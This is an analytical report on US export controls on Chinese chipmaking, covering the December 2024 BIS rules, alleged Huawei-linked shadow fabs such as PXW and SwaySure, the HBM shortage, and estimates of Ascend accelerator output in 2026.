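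Suppose that an etching machine can switch between gases in 400 milliseconds and control a wafer's temperature in 15 separate zones. It meets the node-agnostic category's thresholds of 500 milliseconds and 10 zones, but not the country-wide control's stricter thresholds of 300 milliseconds and 20 zones. Suppose also that the machine meets the node-agnostic category's other conditions and contains a chip, that US parts make up 15 per cent of the foreign-made versions, and that the seller has no reason to think the buyer makes advanced-node chips.

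| Buyer | Where the machine is made and shipped from | Before December 2024 | Under the December 2024 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| PXW | United States | Licence needed, presumption of denial | No change |
| PXW | A US company's plant in Malaysia | No US licence needed | Licence needed, presumption of denial |
| PXW | A Japanese company's plant in Japan | No US licence needed | No change |
| SwaySure | United States | No licence needed | Licence needed, presumption of denial |
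| SwaySure | A US company's plant in Malaysia | No US licence needed | Licence needed, presumption of denial |
| SwaySure | A Japanese company's plant in Japan | No US licence needed | No change |

For PXW, only the Malaysian case changed. American toolmakers could previously have supplied the company from factories abroad if they kept the US content low enough, but now they cannot. SwaySure also lost access to the American machine. US law still allows both firms to buy the Japanese machine, although Japan's own export controls may stop the sale.

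If the Japanese version of the machine had 30 per cent US content, it would need a US licence for PXW both before and after December 2024, and for SwaySure from the day SwaySure was listed. If the machine were an etching machine outside the sensitive categories, BIS would still presume denial for PXW but would decide an application for SwaySure on its merits.

The Footnote 5 requirements took effect for suppliers on 31 December 2024, four weeks after BIS announced them. Goods already in transit on 2 January could still be delivered until the end of that month.

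### Memory chips and successor companies

Two other parts of the December 2024 package are relevant to the shadow fabs. The first is a control on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside an AI accelerator and feeds it data. BIS noted that Chinese accelerators relied on imported HBM, and it required a licence to send such memory to China. It set the technical threshold low enough to cover every HBM stack then in production. The HBM control was one of several changes to the list of controlled items, which added eight categories and revised eight others, according to *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024), a summary by the law firm Covington.

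BIS also changed its definition of an advanced-node memory chip, which matters for a memory company like SwaySure. The old test for DRAM, the main type of working memory, was a half-pitch (a measure of how closely lines are spaced) of 18 nm or less. Manufacturers could pack in much more memory without meeting that test, by using more compact cells or stacking them in layers. Under the new test, a chip is advanced if each memory cell takes up less than 0.0019 square micrometres or if the chip holds more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre. If SwaySure ever manufactured the new memory design that SemiAnalysis credits it with, the chip could count as advanced whatever its half-pitch.

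The second part is a set of warning signs, which BIS calls red flags, for suppliers to check for before they ship. Several describe the kind of arrangement that critics had accused Huawei of using. A supplier should be suspicious if a new customer's managers or lead engineers overlap with those of a listed company, or if a new customer asks for something designed for a company now on the list. It should also be suspicious if a fab that supposedly makes older chips orders equipment for advanced ones, or if its building is physically connected to an advanced fab.

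A red flag requires a supplier to resolve its doubts before going ahead, but does not itself ban the sale. The supplier decides whether its doubts are resolved, with a sale at stake. Red flags are still the closest the 2024 rules come to dealing with a shadow fab that BIS has not yet listed.

### The affiliates rule

An Entity List entry traditionally covered only the organisations named in it, so a listed company could buy through an unlisted subsidiary. In September 2025 BIS issued the affiliates rule, often called the 50% rule, which applied a listed organisation's restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed organisations.

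The rule was in force for about six weeks before BIS suspended it for one year on 10 November 2025. Shortly before that year ended, BIS extended the suspension until 10 January 2027 (BIS, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) connects the extension to the truce between the two governments. As of early December 2026, the Entity List therefore has no general ownership test.

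The affiliates rule's ownership test would probably not have covered PXW's sister firms anyway, because it applies only to companies that a listed firm owns. On paper, PXW, SwaySure and Pengxinxu belong to an investment company of the Shenzhen government. BIS did not list that company in December 2024, and there is no public record of Huawei owning half of any of the three. The rule would cover a subsidiary that PXW set up, but not another fab that the city set up, even if Huawei bought every chip the fab made.

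BIS could get around this by listing the investment company. With the affiliates rule in force, the listing would restrict every company in which the investor held a majority, including any that had nothing to do with Huawei.

### Other measures in 2026

The United States has also tightened controls on Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry. Until December 2024 one of the group's companies, Shanghai Huahong Grace, was a "validated end-user", so it could receive approved American goods without individual licences. BIS withdrew that status in the same rule that listed SwaySure. In 2026 the US government halted shipments of chipmaking tools to Hua Hong.

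BIS's most recent rule, in force since 19 November 2026, mainly restricts other routes to advanced chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires licences for AI chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. It also tightens the checks that BIS introduced in early 2025 for foundries and packaging companies, leaving them fewer ways to show that a chip from an unapproved designer is not a restricted AI chip. These provisions make it harder for Chinese companies to use factories and data centres abroad, but they do not affect which machines PXW can buy.

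In late 2026, Congress was also considering proposals on chipmaking equipment. New restrictions on American machines would make little difference to PXW, which can already buy almost none. It would lose more if the United States ended the exemption for Japan and the Netherlands, or persuaded their governments to restrict the company themselves.

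## Have shadow fabs undermined the limits on China's AI accelerators?

Companies that BIS later put on the Entity List over their ties to Huawei had already bought large amounts of foreign chipmaking equipment. There is much less evidence that this equipment has produced any of Huawei's Ascend accelerators. SMIC and TSMC made the Ascend chips whose manufacturer is publicly known. By 2026 the main limit on output was a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which a logic fab such as PXW's cannot relieve.

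### How much equipment did the network buy?

Patel and colleagues expected Huawei's alleged network to spend $7.3 billion on foreign equipment in 2024, 27 per cent more than in 2023. In two years the network had gone from almost nothing to the fourth-largest buyer in the world. The total depends on which companies are counted as part of the network.

One example is Pengjin High-Tech, a startup working with gallium nitride (a material for power and radio chips), which was building a cleanroom across the street from PXW. Pengjin was not on the Entity List at the time, so it could import nearly all the machines that PXW could not, including many that can be used to make 7 nm chips. Satellite images also showed an unlisted Pensun fab next to SMIC, and a bridge between two SMIC buildings, only one of which was on the list. An automated track can carry wafers across that bridge.

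The bridge between the two SMIC buildings is fair evidence that they work as one fab. But no image shows a machine leaving Pengjin for PXW. Patel and colleagues infer from the companies' locations and SMIC's example that Pengjin shares machines with PXW. This inference is reasonable but not proven.

The toolmakers' sales records are stronger evidence. In October 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP published a study using data from Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, ASML and Tokyo Electron, which together have 80 to 85 per cent of the world market. The five companies' sales to China came to $38 billion in their 2024 financial years, 66 per cent more than in 2022 and 39 per cent of their total revenue. That figure covers all their Chinese customers, including many with no alleged link to Huawei. The $7.3 billion estimate is about a fifth of that, which is plausible, although the two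 figures cover slightly different suppliers and periods.

SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiEn were each among the 30 largest Chinese customers of all five toolmakers between 2022 and 2024. This shows that the plants bought equipment on a large scale, but not who controlled them.

PXW was a top-30 customer of two of the five toolmakers, which is the best public evidence that it has a real plant with machines in it. Some of the purchases may date from 2022, before the US blacklisted it, and Dutch and Japanese companies could mostly keep selling to it afterwards. In 2024 ASML sold $2.98 billion of equipment to Chinese companies that were already under some form of US restriction, and Tokyo Electron sold $1.23 billion. The three American toolmakers together sold $786 million. Because blacklisted fabs could still buy from foreign suppliers, they had less need for an unlisted fab nearby to buy equipment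 for them.

The committee found that Lam's sales to Chinese companies already under restriction fell by about $900 million between 2023 and 2024, while its sales to all the companies under restriction by February 2025 rose from $1.7 billion to $3.7 billion. By subtraction, companies in the second group that Washington had not yet restricted went from about 10 per cent of Lam's Chinese revenue to about 52 per cent. The committee concluded that Lam "may have" redirected sales to substitutes for the restricted firms.

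Stockpiling by the memory maker CXMT may also explain part of the jump. The committee counts a company as restricted if it is on any of three government lists, so it counts CXMT, which was not on the Entity List. According to Patel and colleagues, CXMT stockpiled years' worth of machines in 2024 because it expected BIS to list it. CXMT was a major customer of four of the five toolmakers. If Lam was one of the four, some of the new sales had little to do with Huawei's fabs. The committee did not examine whether the toolmakers had complied with export law, and did not accuse any of them of breaking it.

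### The argument for country-wide bans

The committee wanted the United States and its allies to control equipment exports to China as a whole. Its proposal covered all machines that can process 300 mm wafers, the size that modern fabs use, and any others that China would struggle to replace. If Japan and the Netherlands refused to match the controls, Washington would impose them on Japanese and Dutch machines through a foreign direct product rule.

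ASML's orders allow a rough comparison of country-wide and fab-specific controls. In late 2023 the Dutch government restricted three of the company's most advanced deep-ultraviolet lithography machines for all of China, and Chinese orders for two of them dropped to zero. An older model, the NXT:1980i, needed a US licence only if it was going to certain advanced fabs. It can also make 7 nm chips, though less efficiently, and Chinese orders for it nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. Some of the increase probably came from buyers who could no longer get the newer models, and the sales figures do not show which fabs received the machines. But a country-wide ban has the advantage that it can be enforced without identifying the real buyer.

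The committee also pointed out that 69 per cent of the toolmakers' Chinese revenue in 2024 came from state-owned companies. It argued that Chinese companies can help each other evade the rules even if they have no corporate link for BIS to find.

A ban on this scale would be expensive, because China provides more than a third of the toolmakers' revenue. If the allies did not join, American companies could argue more convincingly that they were losing business to foreign rivals. The committee quoted Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, who said that if China could not grow, "the fabs would be built somewhere else". But he was talking about demand in 2030, and he allowed for a temporary disruption.

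Patel and colleagues list further drawbacks of a narrower proposal, which would apply US rules to a foreign machine with any American content if it was going to a restricted fab. They expect the proposal to offend allied governments, provoke severe retaliation from China and lead foreign toolmakers to try to design American parts out of their products. They would accept these drawbacks because of what they think is at stake in AI. A country-wide ban that Washington forced on its allies would presumably have the same drawbacks, and larger ones.

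The two proposals differ most on older chips. The committee would restrict equipment for logic chips up to 40 nm, partly because fabs can also use much of that equipment for finer processes. Patel and colleagues think it is largely too late to hold back China's production of older chips, since Chinese toolmakers can already supply much of the equipment. Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market rose from 6 per cent in 2020 to 14 per cent in 2023, and a ban would give them most of the rest. The committee counters that Beijing may already be giving these companies as much money as they can absorb.

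### Who has made the Ascend chips?

SMIC makes the Ascend 950PR, Huawei's main accelerator in 2026, on its N+3 process, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. Many of the previous generation's chips came from Taiwan. Patel and colleagues reported in September 2025 that Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of export controls. (A die is a single piece of patterned silicon, and an accelerator may contain several.) The research institute Epoch AI says Huawei bought about $500 million of TSMC's 7 nm wafers in 2024 through Sophgo, which Epoch describes as a shell company.

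Each Ascend 910C contains two dies, so TSMC's dies were enough for up to 1.45 million 910Cs. TSMC's supply of these dies is the largest known breach of the limits on Ascend production. It happened because TSMC did not establish who its customer was, and it did not require a secret fab in Shenzhen.

None of these accounts reports that PXW has made an Ascend die. The Select Committee comes closest. It calls PXW "a major Huawei fab" focused on advanced logic chips, such as those for AI, but does not identify any chip made at the plant. The Financial Times grouped PXW with makers of older logic chips, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Builds 7nm AI Chip Line* (2025).

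That Financial Times investigation, published in spring 2025, is the main evidence that Huawei has been building an advanced fab of its own. It reported that Huawei was the main company behind three plants in Guanlan, a district of Shenzhen. Huawei ran one, which was meant to make 7 nm phone processors and Ascend chips. The other two belonged to SwaySure and the toolmaker SiCarrier. The investigation was based on unnamed sources, visits to the area and satellite images of construction since 2022.

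Summaries of the investigation disagree about whether the plant was already operating. TrendForce says construction was nearly complete but the plant would not be fully operational for at least a year, because Huawei planned to rely on untested Chinese machines. heise's *Huawei is now apparently also a chip manufacturer* says the plant had already started up and that PXW and Pensun were to operate fabs nearby. TrendForce is probably right, since the original story's opening, reproduced in OODA Loop's *Satellite images reveal Huawei’s advanced chip production line in China*, says Huawei "is building" the line.

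Huawei probably has some kind of chip line by now. The Next Web's *China's answer to ASML runs on Zeiss lenses, Financial Times reports* says the company is testing a Chinese lithography machine on its own production lines. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei is adding two dedicated fabs of unclear ownership, which could eventually exceed the current output of comparable SMIC lines. But testing a machine is a long way from mass production, and nobody appears to have traced an Ascend chip to Guanlan. Huawei denies any affiliation with SiCarrier.

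### Output in 2026

Early official estimates of Ascend output were low. In 2025 the US government's assessment was that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 Ascend chips in China that year. Patel and colleagues thought this was far off and put total production at 805,000, including chips with TSMC dies. Epoch AI later arrived at almost the same number. For 2026, its median estimate is 1.5 million, which it divides by the source of the memory:

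| Accelerator | Estimated units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, not HBM, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Mostly HBM stockpiled before the December 2024 controls |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from two Chinese makers, CXMT and XMC |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

About a third of these accelerators therefore depend on foreign HBM, and the stockpile is due to run out in 2026. The exact mix is uncertain, and Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative.

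Patel and colleagues predicted in 2025 that Chinese-made HBM would support only 250,000 to 300,000 accelerators in 2026. That now looks about right. Huawei beat the forecast for total output by drawing on old stock and by designing the 950PR to work without HBM. Without HBM, the 950PR moves data to and from memory at half the rate of the older 910C, so it is better suited to processing a prompt than to generating the answer.

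Huawei's earlier target was up to 1.6 million dies in 2026, including dies in stock, according to *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, a Bloomberg story carried by Gulf News. At two dies per accelerator, that would be enough for at most 800,000 accelerators.

News from the autumn of 2026 suggests that the HBM shortage is getting worse. *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (China Economic Review, 2026), citing Reuters' sources, reports that Huawei raised the price of the 950DT by 20 to 50 per cent in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000). In November, *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) relayed a report by The Information that Huawei had asked some customers to find their own HBM. A Shenzhen broker said one unit of a recent type of HBM cost about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. Huawei had reportedly told customers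 that its next flagship, the Ascend 960DT, would mostly use memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. US rules bar both companies from selling that memory to China, and both say they comply.

Later that month, Downing wrote in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (2026) that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume and that Huawei had not named the source of the HBM it was shipping. If so, Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 accelerators with Chinese HBM may be too high. Huawei also plans to present an HBM design with twice the data-pin density of the chips that Samsung and SK Hynix now mass-produce, according to TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026), but the design will not help much until a company can manufacture it.

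### What would one more fab add?

Suppose PXW, or another plant like it, mastered SMIC's process and made only Ascend 950 dies, each about 400 square millimetres. A standard approximation for the number of whole dies on a wafer, allowing for waste at the edge, is π*r*²/*A* − 2π*r*/√(2*A*), where *r* is the wafer's radius and *A* is the die's area. This gives about 143 dies for a 300 mm wafer.

Many of those dies would not work. In an illustration from Epoch AI, 70 per cent of phone processors measuring 137 square millimetres work. If defects fall at random, the working share shrinks exponentially with area, so for the 400-square-millimetre Ascend die it would be 0.7 raised to the power of 400/137, or about 35 per cent.

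| Step | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers per month | 20,000 | The most SMIC capacity that Patel and colleagues' baseline for Ascend requires |
| Usable dies per wafer | About 50 | 35 per cent of 143 |
| Dies per accelerator | 2 | Epoch AI |
| Accelerators per year | About 6 million | 20,000 × 12 × 50 ÷ 2 |

If memory were unlimited, one such fab could add four times Huawei's estimated output for 2026, before packaging losses. The yield is the least reliable figure in this estimate. Tom's Hardware says SMIC gets substantially fewer good dies per wafer than TSMC on equivalent processes. If only 10 per cent of the dies worked, the fab would add about 1.7 million accelerators.

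If HBM is the limit, the same fab would add no 950DTs. Chinese HBM might support 240,000 of them, which would require 480,000 dies, or about 800 wafers a month at the higher yield. That is far less than the 60,000 wafers a month that Patel and colleagues estimate for SMIC's total advanced capacity in 2026.

The 950PR is an exception because it does not need HBM. Tom's Hardware expects supply to fall short of demand. On these figures, a fab making just 2,500 wafers a month could double 950PR output if Huawei could get enough of the slower memory. A working 7 nm shadow fab could therefore raise accelerator output even during the HBM shortage, though mainly of the less capable chip.

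### The SwaySure memory plant

Because HBM is so scarce, a shadow fab that made memory could matter more than PXW. *Huawei reportedly backs 12-inch DRAM fab to reduce memory dependence* (Li, July 2026) covered reports that Huawei, SwaySure and the Chinese government were jointly building a memory plant in Shenzhen.

The sourcing is thin. tbreak, a technology news site, traces the details to a single account on X, which said the plant would start with 28 nm DRAM and process about 140,000 wafers a month. That would be more than half of CXMT's current capacity. An XDA Developers article excerpted in Slashdot's *Is Huawei Building Its Own DRAM Fab?* notes that the 140,000 figure is not new and that, according to public records, SwaySure is already running a production line. The July story may therefore partly retell older plans. Huawei denies the claims, according to TechRadar's *Leaving Apple,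 Intel, and Nvidia in the dust?*.

SwaySure is among the toolmakers' largest customers, which is better evidence that it is a serious manufacturer. But 28 nm DRAM would be well behind the roughly 18 nm at which US rules have treated DRAM as advanced. Making HBM also requires stacking the chips, which is hard to do reliably. Epoch AI expects SwaySure to have meaningful HBM capacity by 2030. There is no sign yet that it supplies memory for Ascend chips.

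### Did the controls fail, or slow China down?

The best argument that the controls failed is that Huawei's output keeps growing and its main rival, Nvidia, is now largely shut out of China. Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output for 2026 is nearly double its figure for 2025. SMIC makes 7 nm-class chips without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the technology used to make the world's densest chips, and aims to increase its most advanced capacity fivefold in two years. Huawei expects about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek optimised its V4 model for Huawei's Ascend chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says the company's share of the Chinese market has fallen to zero and that US policy has "largely backfired". Huang has an obvious commercial interest, and Beijing has also told Chinese companies to limit their use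 of Nvidia chips in China. But demand from customers who can't buy Nvidia's products will help Huawei improve its own.

Comparisons of total computing power support the view that the controls slowed China. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2026 output will equal 880,000 of Nvidia's H100s, an accelerator that first shipped in 2022. That is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's own output, which will equal 23 million. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei's share could stay around 1 per cent until 2028. Patel and colleagues calculated in 2025 that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough HBM, but only about 300,000 without foreign supplies. They also noted that Beijing had asked Washington during trade talks to relax the HBM controls, which suggests that the controls were hurting China.

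The 5 million figure probably overstates the effect on China's access to computing power, because without controls many Chinese companies would have bought Nvidia chips instead. Even so, the evidence that the controls slowed China is stronger for now, and the gap in output is too large to be explained by errors in the estimates. Most of the delay comes from the lack of EUV machines and HBM, which China as a whole cannot legally import. It is much harder to find any effect on Ascend production from PXW's listing, or from the two years when its sister firms could still buy American machines.
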